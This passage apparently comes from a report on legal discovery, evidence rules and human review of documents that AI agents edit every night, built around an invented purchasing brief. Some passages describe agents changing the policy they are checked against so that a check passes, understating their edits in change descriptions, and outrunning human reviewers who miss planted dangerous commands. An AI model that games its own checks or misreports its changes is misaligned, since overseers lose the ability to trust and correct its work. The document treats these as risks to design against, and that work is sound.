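Magistrate Judge Katherine Parker sided with Noom. She reasoned that people attach a file because it is a necessary part of the message, but a linked document may or may not be. For example, a legal memo can link to the cases it cites, and a link to a SharePoint folder doesn't make the whole folder an attachment. If the plaintiffs couldn't find the document behind a link, they could ask Noom to identify it. The dispute was mainly about matching links to files, so *Noom* gives little support to a company that wants to hand over revision 305 instead of revision 212.

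Noom also benefited because its agreement with the plaintiffs didn't define links as attachments. The ticket seller StubHub had explicitly agreed to treat links as attachments, and a court enforced that agreement in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *E-Discovery Hyperlinks Debate Won’t Resolve Technical Challenges* (2024). StubHub then found that it couldn't comply and asked to change the agreement. The court called it "foolish" to have agreed without properly checking what was feasible, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen (2026). A company with self-updating documents should try retrieving a three-month-old version before promising to produce one.

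### Uber: an archive that returns the latest text

The Uber litigation, in which passengers allege sexual assaults by drivers, dealt with old versions of documents linked in emails. Uber archived its email with Google Vault, Google's tool for keeping and searching company data. According to Sidley's summary of the April 2024 order, Vault didn't automatically keep each linked document as it stood when the email was sent. If someone edited the document afterwards, an export from Vault contained the text as of the export date. Some tools could fetch earlier versions for live accounts but not for archived messages, so Uber's staff had to find those versions by hand.

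In the example of the invented brief, an export on 15 June would pair the manager's archived email with revision 305 rather than the March text. The company could easily make the mistake of thinking that archiving the email had preserved the March text.

The plaintiffs proposed a computer program to find the old versions automatically. Their consultant had based it on an anonymous post on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and the post's author admitted that the code didn't work. Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros refused to make Uber develop it. But she accepted that a contemporaneous version can "support an inference regarding who knew what, when". She also gave less weight to Uber's complaints about the burden, because Vault's limits had been widely known for years and Uber had chosen to use it anyway.

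Her compromise order gave Uber no general duty to produce contemporaneous versions, but let the plaintiffs choose up to 200 links for it to trace by hand. For the rest, Uber had to provide the closest version it could reasonably get and mark whether each one was contemporaneous, according to FTI Consulting's *Developments in Case Law Underscore Complexities of Linked Content* (2025). Adding the label takes very little effort. If the company produced revision 305 marked "non contemporaneous", the customer's lawyers would at least know to ask for an earlier one.

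### Carvana: what a March version costs

The most detailed court orders come from a lawsuit in Arizona, where investors accuse Carvana, an online used-car dealer, of fraud over its stock price. Carvana offered the current versions of the Google Drive documents linked in its emails. The investors objected that months or years of edits had hidden what the people on each email had seen. Carvana replied that the software Forensic Email Collector (FEC) would collect inaccurate versions that nobody could authenticate.

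In August 2025, Magistrate Judge John Boyle ordered a test involving two custodians (people whose files a party has to search), whom the investors could choose. For each of the custodians' emails, Carvana had to produce the last document version that predated the message. The legal blog eDiscovery Today reports that Boyle refused to excuse Carvana altogether "simply because they elected to use" cloud software that made the task difficult.

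Carvana later said that the test had taken 1,170 hours and cost more than $200,000, or $425 per document. That was 105 times the cost of ordinary methods, which implies they cost about $4 per document. Many of the linked documents still contained edits made after the email. The investors then reduced their request to 1,000 emails from any of 25 custodians, with the option to ask for more if the search proved useful.

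In January 2026, Boyle allowed Carvana's opponents to select 250 emails. Carvana had to use FEC to search for the documents linked in those emails and produce the most contemporaneous versions within ten days of receiving the list, according to eDiscovery Today's *Select 250 Responsive Emails with Hyperlinked Attachments, Says Court* (2026). For documents linked in all other relevant emails, Carvana still had to provide the most contemporaneous version that an ordinary Google Vault search could find.

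The order also covered the reverse problem, where lawyers have a document from the archive but don't know which email linked to it. The investors wanted Carvana to search for every such email. Boyle denied the request because they hadn't explained how the search would work, but he let them choose 200 archived documents for Carvana to try to trace. In the invented lawsuit, such a search could lead from the brief to the manager's email of 14 March, but it wouldn't recover revision 212.

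A commenter on the blog post, who appears to know the tools well, disputes Carvana's figures. The commenter calls the claimed difficulty "absolutely absurd" and says that FEC could have fetched the current and contemporaneous versions together when Carvana first collected its email. This is one anonymous opinion, but the point about timing is reasonable, because a company that collects only the latest versions and then has to go back for the earlier ones pays for the work twice.

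### How an agent changes the argument

The people asking for old versions are usually plaintiffs, who argue that the linked text is evidence. The people resisting are usually defendants, who argue that the cost is out of proportion to the text's value. ACEDS's *Carvana and the New Hyperlink Fight* (2026), by the attorney Kelly Twigger, advises both sides to bring proof. The requesting side should explain why the current version isn't good enough, and the resisting side should show what it tested, what failed and what the work would cost. If the exact version is unavailable, Twigger thinks a company should produce the closest one and explain the gap.

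HaystackID's *New Cases Spotlight the Need to Right-Size “Family” Productions of Hyperlinked Documents* is more favourable to defendants. It emphasises that courts have not ordered anyone to produce every linked document with its email, and have sometimes refused to order any production when plaintiffs didn't show that the documents were relevant.

With a nightly agent, relevance is much easier to show. The customer's lawyers know that the brief has changed since March, and a single diff would show that the warning threshold did too. The burden depends mostly on how the company stored the brief. If it is in Git with its history intact, retrieving revision 212 takes seconds and the $425 argument is hopeless. If it was in an online editor that deletes some old versions, the company may be telling the truth when it says the text no longer exists.

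The courts' test is also less reliable when a document is edited every night. The version just before an email is a good guide to what the sender had seen, but the recipient may open the link much later. If the colleague first clicked on the manager's link on 20 April, the page showed revision 249, with the 60-day threshold. To establish what both of them knew, the customer's lawyers would need revisions 212 and 249, and an access log showing when each person opened the brief. Even a delay of a day or two could matter with this agent, because it edits the brief more often than most people would.

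The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute whose guidance US courts often cite, published its *Commentary on Discovery of Collaboration Platforms Data* in April 2025. The law firm Freshfields, in *Are Hyperlinks the New Email Attachments in Civil Discovery?*, refers companies to the commentary as part of a body of guidance that is still changing. It also advises them to decide how to handle links and version histories before anyone sues.

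### Can a court accept revision 212 as evidence?

Finding revision 212 doesn't guarantee that a jury will see it. The Federal Rules of Evidence set separate tests for whether a document is genuine, whether a copy is acceptable, and whether a party can use the document to prove that its contents are true. The last two columns of the table are inferences.

| Federal rules | What they require, in plain words | Revision 212 | Revision 305 |
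|---|---|---|---|
| 901, authentication | Enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party says it is | Probably passes as the 14 March text if the manager or the version history identifies it | Passes as the 15 June text, but not as what the manager read |
| 902(13) and (14), certification | A qualified person's written certificate, which can replace a live witness for a system's output or a verified copy | Could cover the version history and a copy with a matching hash | Could do the same, but only for the June text |
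| 1001 to 1003, originals and duplicates | An original or accurate duplicate, when a party wants to prove what a document said | An accurate PDF or printout should be enough | Neither an original nor a duplicate of the March text |
| 803(6), business records | A routine record, made near the time from the information of someone with knowledge | Plausible for the March delivery figures | Weak for March, because the agent wrote it three months later |

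Authentication depends on what a party says the document is. Revision 305 is a genuine document, but it would be a false exhibit if a lawyer described it as the brief behind the contract. The manager could identify revision 212 from memory, but few people remember the exact figures in a table after several months. It is safer for an administrator to explain how the version history works and show that it returns the right text. Rule 901(b)(9) allows this proof for any process that produces an accurate result.

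Under Rule 902(13), the administrator can usually authenticate the record with a written certificate. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data and normally relies on a hash. To prove that the file hasn't changed since 14 March, the company needs a hash from that date. The company must give the other side notice of either certificate, and the other side can still challenge it. The other side can also argue that the document is authentic but wrong.

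A party might also claim that a copy of revision 212 is a fake made with AI. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has a working draft, Rule 901(c), for such claims. The challenger would first have to produce evidence of fabrication. The party offering the document would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. A witness who recognises the document wouldn't normally be enough to meet that standard. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, says the committee wants the draft ready in case it is needed. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 respondents had dealt with deepfake issues.

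Revision 212 would be a fake in this sense if someone had generated it in June and passed it off as the March brief, but not merely because an agent wrote it.

The rules on originals are fairly lenient. For electronic information, Rule 1001 treats any accurate printout or readable output as an original, and Rule 1003 accepts a duplicate unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or it would be unfair to use the copy. A text that software rebuilds from 93 diffs should qualify if the company can show that the result is accurate. If every copy is gone, Rule 1004 lets a party prove the contents in other ways, such as the manager's testimony, unless that party lost or destroyed the originals in bad faith.

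The Carvana investors relied on this body of law, known as the best evidence rule. They argued that they were entitled to the contemporaneous version if it existed, and otherwise to a later one. Boyle instead based the January order on the balance between burden and benefit.

Rule 803(6), which provides a hearsay exception for routine business records, matters only for some uses of the brief. Hearsay is, roughly, an out-of-court statement used to prove that what it says is true. If the customer uses revision 212 only to show that the manager saw a warning, it isn't hearsay, because the manager saw the warning whether or not it was correct. The hearsay rule may apply if either side uses the brief to prove that the supplier was 45 days late.

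The nightly schedule helps show that the brief is routine, but the exception also depends on the information having come from someone who knew the facts. The agent never saw a delivery and only summarised dates that warehouse staff may have recorded. The other side could argue that the summary is untrustworthy, perhaps by citing the ledgers that models garbled in Laban and colleagues' tests. The original delivery records would be better evidence.

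The customer might not need Rule 803(6), because a party can generally use its opponent's own statements against it. It is less clear whether a sentence that no employee wrote or approved counts as the company's statement. A court might well say it does, since the company published the brief for its managers to use. It may matter that a named person had approved the warning rule, even if nobody reviewed that night's figures.

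### When the March version is gone

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure deals with lost electronic evidence. A court can act under it only if:

1. The company should have preserved the information because a lawsuit was under way or reasonably foreseeable.
2. The information was lost because the company didn't take reasonable steps to keep it.
3. Nobody can restore it or replace it from another source.

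If the loss also harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, but no more than necessary. For example, the judge might let both sides tell the jury about the missing revision. The judge can impose severe penalties only after finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. The judge can then presume that the lost text was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against the company.

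Suppose the agent saved the brief 20 times a night, SharePoint's 500-version limit removed revision 212 in early April, and the customer's lawyer first threatened to sue on 1 May. The company would have lost its best evidence, but Rule 37(e) probably wouldn't apply, because nobody expected a lawsuit when the revision was removed. Other recordkeeping laws could still have required the company to keep the text.

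If automatic deletion removed revision 212 in September, the company would be in a much weaker position, because it had four months to turn off the version limit. It could still avoid penalties by finding the PDF in the contract file. It couldn't recover revision 212 by rerunning the agent, and it could reconstruct it from revision 305 only if it had complete diffs.

Forgetting to change a setting is careless, but it doesn't by itself prove an intention to hide anything. An agent that deletes old versions while tidying a folder raises a newer question, because the rule concerns a party's intent and the agent isn't a party. A judge would presumably look at the intent of the people who configured and instructed it. If someone told the agent to "clean up the history" a week after the lawyer's letter arrived, the party probably couldn't excuse the deletion by saying that software did it.

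### Does the company have to stop the agent?

The duty to preserve evidence comes mainly from court decisions, and it starts when a party can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. The duty covers information, so a company should usually be able to keep the agent running as long as it saves every relevant state. The committee's notes on the 2015 version of Rule 37(e) support this. Under these notes, a computer system's routine, good-faith operation is relevant to whether a company took reasonable steps to preserve information, but a foreseeable lawsuit may require the company to intervene in that operation.

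For the invented brief, the company should suspend automatic deletion on 1 May and immediately make a protected copy of every surviving revision. Before each later run, it should also save the text, sources, instructions and logs, because a dispute about the threshold could depend on any of them. The agent can then write revision 261 or 306 without destroying evidence.

The company should pause the agent if it can't do all of this by the next run, since a late update does less harm than lost evidence. It should also pause the agent if the agent can edit the protected copies. Even with good backups, the agent shouldn't be able to read the lawyers' emails, because it might put confidential legal advice in a brief that many employees read, or rewrite the disputed passage in light of the lawsuit.

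A court can require a company to preserve records without shutting down the system that produces them. In May 2025, in the copyright litigation that The New York Times and others had brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and ChatGPT stayed online. The order was controversial because it covered conversations that users had deleted. Its requirement that OpenAI keep saving new logs ended that September.

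Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. The sample was far larger than Carvana's 250 emails, but in both cases the judge used a sample to limit the burden. The OpenAI orders concerned separate chats, so they don't settle how a company should preserve a single document that keeps changing.

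### Would proposed Rule 707 apply to the brief?

US federal courts have no special evidence rule for AI output. Proposed Rule 707 would create one for AI evidence that resembles expert testimony but comes without an expert. The concern is that a party could avoid Rule 702, the reliability test for experts, by presenting a program's conclusion directly. In an example quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin says that no existing rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant committed the crime.

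The advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. The comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

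On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule for now. It preferred a revised draft that replaces the term "machine-generated", which most commenters considered too broad, with "artificial intelligence". Under that draft, the party offering the evidence would have to give notice and show that the output is based on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Showing this would ordinarily require an expert, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

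Whether the revised draft would apply to the invented brief depends on what a party wanted to prove with the brief. The answers in the table are inferences from the draft's wording.

| What a party wants to prove with revision 212 | Would the draft rule apply? |
|---|---|
| The manager saw a warning before signing | Probably not, because it doesn't matter whether the warning was right |
| The supplier was 45 days late | Probably not, if the agent only copied or subtracted dates |
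| The supplier was "high risk", according to the agent's own assessment | Probably yes, because a human witness would need expertise to say so |

So an agent could edit every word of a document without bringing it under Rule 707. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges applying the rule should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If the rule did apply, a company that couldn't say which model produced the "high risk" rating on 14 March would have trouble convincing a judge that the method was reliable.

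The rule's future is uncertain. Furman says the committee planned to study the revised draft with technology experts at its autumn meeting, so Bellin's description of the rule as not having survived public comment is a little too final. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, describes an October 2026 symposium on whether Rules 707 and 901(c) are necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that even if the committee revives Rule 707, the rule can't take effect until at least mid-2029.

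US states have their own evidence rules, and the rules in other countries differ further. In Ontario, the Civil Rules Committee is drafting rules for civil cases that cover AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the committee expected to have the text in November. If Ontario adopts the rules, a Toronto court could apply a specific AI rule to a revision of a brief, while a US federal judge applies only the general evidence rules to the same revision.

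## How can people review documents that never stop changing?

The dispute over the March contract would be easier to settle, and might never have arisen, if someone had noticed the new threshold in April. Few people will read a diff every morning, so a company has to choose which changes a person reviews, and whether to review them before or after readers see them. There are three basic ways to arrange this, and a company can use different ones for different parts of the same document.

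### Three arrangements

The strictest method is to approve each change before it takes effect. The agent writes its nightly revision as a proposal, and the live page changes only if a reviewer reads the diff and accepts it. If the reviewer is on holiday, managers keep reading the old text while proposals pile up. If the agent builds Tuesday's proposal on Monday's and the reviewer then rejects Monday's, someone has to redo Tuesday's.

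Some Wikipedias hold back certain edits in this way. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022), which covers 17 language editions, suggests that the practice has substantial benefits and relatively few drawbacks. But the wikis struggled to find enough people to review the waiting edits.

With scheduled releases, the agent can edit a draft at any time, but managers see only the latest release. For example, on the first of each month, the head of purchasing compares the draft with the previous release, settles anything doubtful and publishes a fixed new version. Nobody has to review a change that the agent made on the 5th and undid on the 9th. But delivery figures can be a month old when a manager relies on them.

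With live editing, every revision takes effect at once and a person reviews it afterwards, perhaps every Friday. Readers never wait for an update, but they may act on an error before the reviewer finds it. If someone has already signed a contract based on the error, restoring the old text doesn't undo the contract.

The table applies the three arrangements to the 93 nights between revisions 212 and 305 of the invented brief.

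| | Approval before each change | Monthly releases | Live editing, weekly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay for a correct update | Until the reviewer acts | Up to a month | None |
| Number of reviews | 93 | 3 | 13 |
| When managers see the 60-day threshold | When someone approves it | 1 May, if someone approves it | 11 April |
| Exposure to error | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer misses, and old figures | Every error for up to a week, and longer if the check misses it |

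Later checks could also cover a random sample of revisions. If a share f of the revisions is faulty, n independent random checks have a 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ chance of finding at least one fault. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) work out what this means for an auditor's budget in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. When a quarter of the items are faulty, nine checks give a 90% chance of finding one. When 5% are faulty, the same chance takes 45 checks, nearly half of the invented brief's 93 revisions. Random checks are therefore likely to reveal a careless agent but also likely to miss a single important edit such as revision 240.

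### Small changes that add up

Reviewers usually compare today's text with yesterday's, which can hide a large change that builds up gradually. Suppose the head of purchasing had reviewed revision 212 and approved it as the baseline. The brief has 200 sentences, and each night the agent rewrites a random 1% of them. Each morning's diff shows about two changed sentences, and a reviewer could easily approve a diff that small 93 times.

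A given sentence has a 0.99 chance of staying unchanged for one night and a 0.99 × 0.99 chance for two. After n nights, the expected share of unchanged sentences is 0.99ⁿ.

| Nights since the baseline | Untouched sentences | Sentences changed at least once, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 2 |
| 7 | 93% | 14 |
| 30 | 74% | 52 |
| 93 | 39% | 121 |
| 365 | 3% | 195 |

By 15 June, the agent has rewritten about 61% of the sentences that the head of purchasing accepted. Revision 305 has two changes from revision 304 and about 121 from revision 212, or slightly fewer if the agent changed some sentences back.

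Real edits aren't random. By June, an agent that rewrote the same two sentences every night would have left 99% of the brief unchanged, while one that never edited the same sentence twice would have changed 93% of it. The daily diffs would be equally small in both cases, so the reviewer needs the baseline to tell them apart. Software researchers have noticed the same problem in code. Bodkin and colleagues cite work by Casserini and others on "agentic entropy", a gradual drift that ordinary diff-based methods miss.

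A baseline also helps reviewers notice missing text. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 AI systems and configurations on ten psychology papers with a total of 100 planted errors. The best caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions, such as a missing statement about whether the researchers had reported every measure. The systems saw only the edited papers. An ordinary diff program would have listed every deletion if given the originals as well. Litvak also cites an earlier benchmark on which language models were bad at finding deletions even when given both versions, so it is safer to leave this comparison to ordinary software.

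Baselines become less useful with age. With 121 changed sentences, the reviewer might as well reread the whole brief, so someone should approve a new baseline every few weeks.

### Approvals that expire

Software can tie an approval to the exact text by storing the snapshot's hash with the reviewer's name and the date, then hashing the current text whenever someone opens the page. If the two hashes match, the page shows "approved by the head of purchasing, 14 March". If they don't, it shows a warning that the text has changed and a link to the approved version.

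Software teams have used expiring approvals for years. Without them, a developer can get a change approved, alter it, and publish something the reviewer never saw. *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, a guide from the open-source security group OpenSSF, recommends a GitHub setting that cancels an approval when new commits arrive. According to GitHub (2023), an approval can also become stale after a change to the version that a proposal builds on. The invented brief depends on other pages in a similar way. Someone who approved "over 30 days late" might want to look again if another page began counting working days instead of calendar days.

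People can also cancel reviews by hand, but on GitHub they have to give a reason (GitHub's *Dismissing reviews on Pull Requests* (2016)). Cancelling a reviewer's objection can unblock a change, so the editing agent's account shouldn't be able to do it. Since July 2026, a project's rules have been able to limit this power to chosen people, teams and apps (GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026)).

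A single hash for the whole brief would be too strict, because the next night's delivery figures would end the approval. The company could instead hash the rules, the explanations and the figures separately. New figures would leave the approval of the rules intact, but changing 30 to 60 in a rule would end it. The page would keep showing the old rule until someone approved the new one. Alternatively, the approval could last until the agent makes a material change, but someone would have to define "material".

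### Which changes are material, and who decides?

A reasonable test is whether the change could lead a reader to a different decision. For the invented brief, the list might look like this:

| Type of change | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Over 30 days late" becomes "over 60" | A person approves it first |
| Obligation | "Must get a second quote" becomes "should" | A person approves it first |
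| Meaning | Lateness runs from the dispatch date, not the agreed delivery date | A person approves it first |
| Deletion | An exception disappears | A person approves it first |
| Routine figure | A delay goes from 45 to 47 days | Software checks it against the delivery records |
| Wording | "As well as" becomes "and" | It waits for the monthly comparison |

Ordinary software can find changed numbers, deleted sentences and edits to words such as "must", "may" and "not". Changes of meaning are harder to find, because a new definition of "late" may involve none of these. A language model can help flag them, and reviewers should treat doubtful cases as material changes.

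The display can also direct a reviewer's attention. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander (2026) worked with developers on a design that starts with an overview, then moves to individual files and then to short passages. It also gives risk ratings for files and lines. This was a design study, so it doesn't show how many more errors people would catch.

The person responsible for the brief should write the list of material changes, and software outside the agent's control should apply it. If the agent decided which changes were material, it could label revision 240 "minor wording changes" and the approval would stay valid. This could happen without any intent to deceive, since Gong and colleagues found that agents' descriptions sometimes understate their edits. The agent can still help if it can add flags but not remove them. The software should also compare each revision with the approved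 version, or the threshold could reach 60 days through changes that are each too small to trigger a review.

### When the agent can edit its own standard

Suppose the invented company keeps its purchasing policy in the same folder as the brief, and the agent can edit both. Every night, a program checks that the brief follows the policy. On 11 April the agent changes 30 to 60 in the brief, finds that the policy still has 30, treats the mismatch as an error, and changes the policy to 60 as well. The check passes because the two documents agree.

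This could easily happen by accident, because agents can edit instruction files in both Karpathy's wiki design and Mintlify's system. An AI reviewer that uses the same file as its standard would also miss the problem.

The standard therefore has to be kept where the agent can read it but not change it. Microsoft's Aspire team, which makes developer tools, does this with its documentation agent. According to GitHub, the agent can't change AGENTS.md (a file of instructions for coding agents) or the security settings, and it can't edit the documentation directly. It describes a proposed change, and a separate program with narrow permissions creates a draft for a person to review.

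The policy used to judge the brief can also change, so the auditor should judge the March signature by the policy in force on 14 March and the June brief by the policy in force in June. The company should keep every version of the policy, with its start date and the name of its approver, and shouldn't apply a new version to earlier decisions. The agent may propose a new policy, but a person should approve it separately from any edit to the brief, so that nobody accepts both with one click.

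Leaving the standard unwritten doesn't solve the problem. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on five short programs, each with a bug that counted as one only under the conventions of its field. One program scheduled aircraft maintenance only after a plane had passed two limits, when passing either should have been enough. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how easily a reviewer could guess the convention. For a program about interest rates, all five reviews criticised something else and declared the code correct. The test was tiny, but an AI reviewer that doesn't know about the company's 30-day rule would likewise have little reason to object to 60 days.

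### Documentation agents at GitHub and Microsoft

GitHub uses the term "continuous documentation" for agents that update documentation as code changes. In January 2026, GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* reported how many of these agents' proposals GitHub's team had merged.

| Agent's task | Proposed | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Update documentation daily | 59 | 57 |
| Shorten wordy documentation | 103 | 88 |
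| Maintain the glossary | 10 | 10 |
| Test the instructions as a beginner would | 21 | 9 |
| Maintain slide decks | 5 | 2 |
| Test the site on different devices | 2 | 2 |

In total, the team merged 168 of 200 proposals, or 84%. The beginner's agent did worse partly because some of its ideas were too ambitious. These rates measure how often proposals were accepted, not whether they were accurate. GitHub advises that AI-written documentation needs "human/agent review", so the reviewer may sometimes have been another agent.

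In the 30 days to 2 June 2026, the Aspire team's agent examined 396 product changes and drafted documentation for 82 of them. The team merged all 82 drafts, a median of 44.8 hours after the product change. It merged 38% within a day and 96% within a week. If approval took that long for the invented brief, the next nightly run would usually start before anyone had approved the previous run's changes.

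The agent requests a review from someone who reviewed the original product change and so knows the subject. It sent 79 of the 82 drafts to the documentation for a particular release, which combines approval of each change with scheduled releases. GitHub takes the perfect merge rate as a sign that the agent chose well, though lenient reviewers would produce the same figure. GitHub does not report how often the agent was wrong in the other 314 cases, when it decided no new documentation was needed.

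### How well do reviewers catch mistakes?

Many agent-written changes leave no sign that a person looked at them. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% showed some human participation. These figures may miss people who approved changes without commenting. Whether an agent or a person wrote the code may also matter less than the figures suggest, because in projects with pull requests from both, people visibly took part in about 30% of each kind.

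People also seem to be reviewing changes less closely. In a study of 2,135 open-source repositories, Bodkin and colleagues counted human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code. By mid-2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for other changes. Over the same period, the share of these other changes that had a formal human review stayed near 80%, so a team that counted only approvals would have missed the decline.

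Documentation may get even less scrutiny than code. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), projects accepted 92% of documentation changes from OpenAI's Codex, compared with an average of 83% across all task types. In *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026), Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues found 119 files that a person had edited after an agent, and in 41 of them the person deleted nothing. The agents' text may have been good, but it's impossible to tell from the data whether anyone checked it.

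Developers say they review AI-written changes more strictly. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in which 61% said they demanded more evidence for these changes. It also found that 44% would block an AI-written change if they were still unsure about it, compared with 19% for a human-written one. But in the paper's experiment, where 385 developers judged code revisions labelled as human or AI work, the label made no clear difference. Greater complexity led the developers to accept more incorrect revisions. Agents tend to reword whole sections, which probably makes their changes harder to review in the same way.

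People probably review less carefully the more often they have to do it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers working with a coding agent. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the study to support making that check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so real users may be more careful.

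In ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Most of the requests were probably harmless, and a plan gives people more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't reflect attention alone. Still, it suggests that people may give more thought to one monthly comparison than to 30 nightly approvals.

Careful reviewers also disagree with each other. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, asked four software maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes without revealing who had written them. After METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed automated tests. The adjustment was large because they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged. The AI changes came from 2024 and 2025 models, but the inconsistency among reviewers doesn't depend on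 the model.

AI reviewers are cheap and don't get tired, but they can't replace a person's approval yet. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 code changes that had passed a benchmark's tests. According to stricter tests and a manual check, 55 were wrong. The largest model, Opus, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no other model or setting accepted a smaller share. These cases were unusually hard, and in 32 of them the task may not have required what the stricter test checked. Opus's reviews cost about 9 cents each, so a company could afford one every night as an extra check.

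Reviewers can catch many more errors when they have access to the sources. In a test in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts against a company's financial statement, with a limit on how many lines it could look up. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A reviewer of the invented brief therefore needs the delivery records as well as the diff. A second reviewer should preferably use a different model, since Litvak found that pooling several models caught many more errors but rerunning the same one didn't.

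### Does review cancel out the time saved?

All this checking could use up the time the agent saves. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which teams that used AI heavily spent 91% longer reviewing each pull request. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which analysed 278,790 review conversations, found that people needed 11.8% more rounds of discussion for AI-written code. AI reviewers also add to the reading, and projects adopted only 16.6% of their code suggestions. One developer quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) complained that "the number of reviewers hasn't changed, and neither has the human attention available".

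The objection holds if reviewers give every revision equal attention. At ten minutes a night, reading each nightly diff of the hypothetical brief for 93 nights would take 15.5 hours, probably more than writing quarterly updates by hand. But if only five revisions made material changes and each took 15 minutes to approve, those approvals and three half-hour monthly comparisons would take 2 hours 45 minutes in total.

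Many reviewers already think this way. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that practitioners were more willing to review AI-written changes with a limited scope, evidence beyond automated tests and a person accountable for them. Despite its testers' results, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Reviewing riskier changes more closely works only if the company sorts the changes correctly. Revising a delay from 45 days to 25, for instance, looks routine but removes a warning. The head of purchasing should therefore read a few supposedly harmless revisions each month. If one is material, the company should add that kind of change to the list.

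The company can also test whether people understand what they approved. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for leading AI developers. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the developer would pause any release that depends on the work until they could. Nobody has tried this yet. A small version for the invented brief would take a few minutes. The auditor would ask the head of purchasing why the threshold is 60 days. If the only reason is that the agent suggested it, the company should go back to 30 days until someone has a better one.
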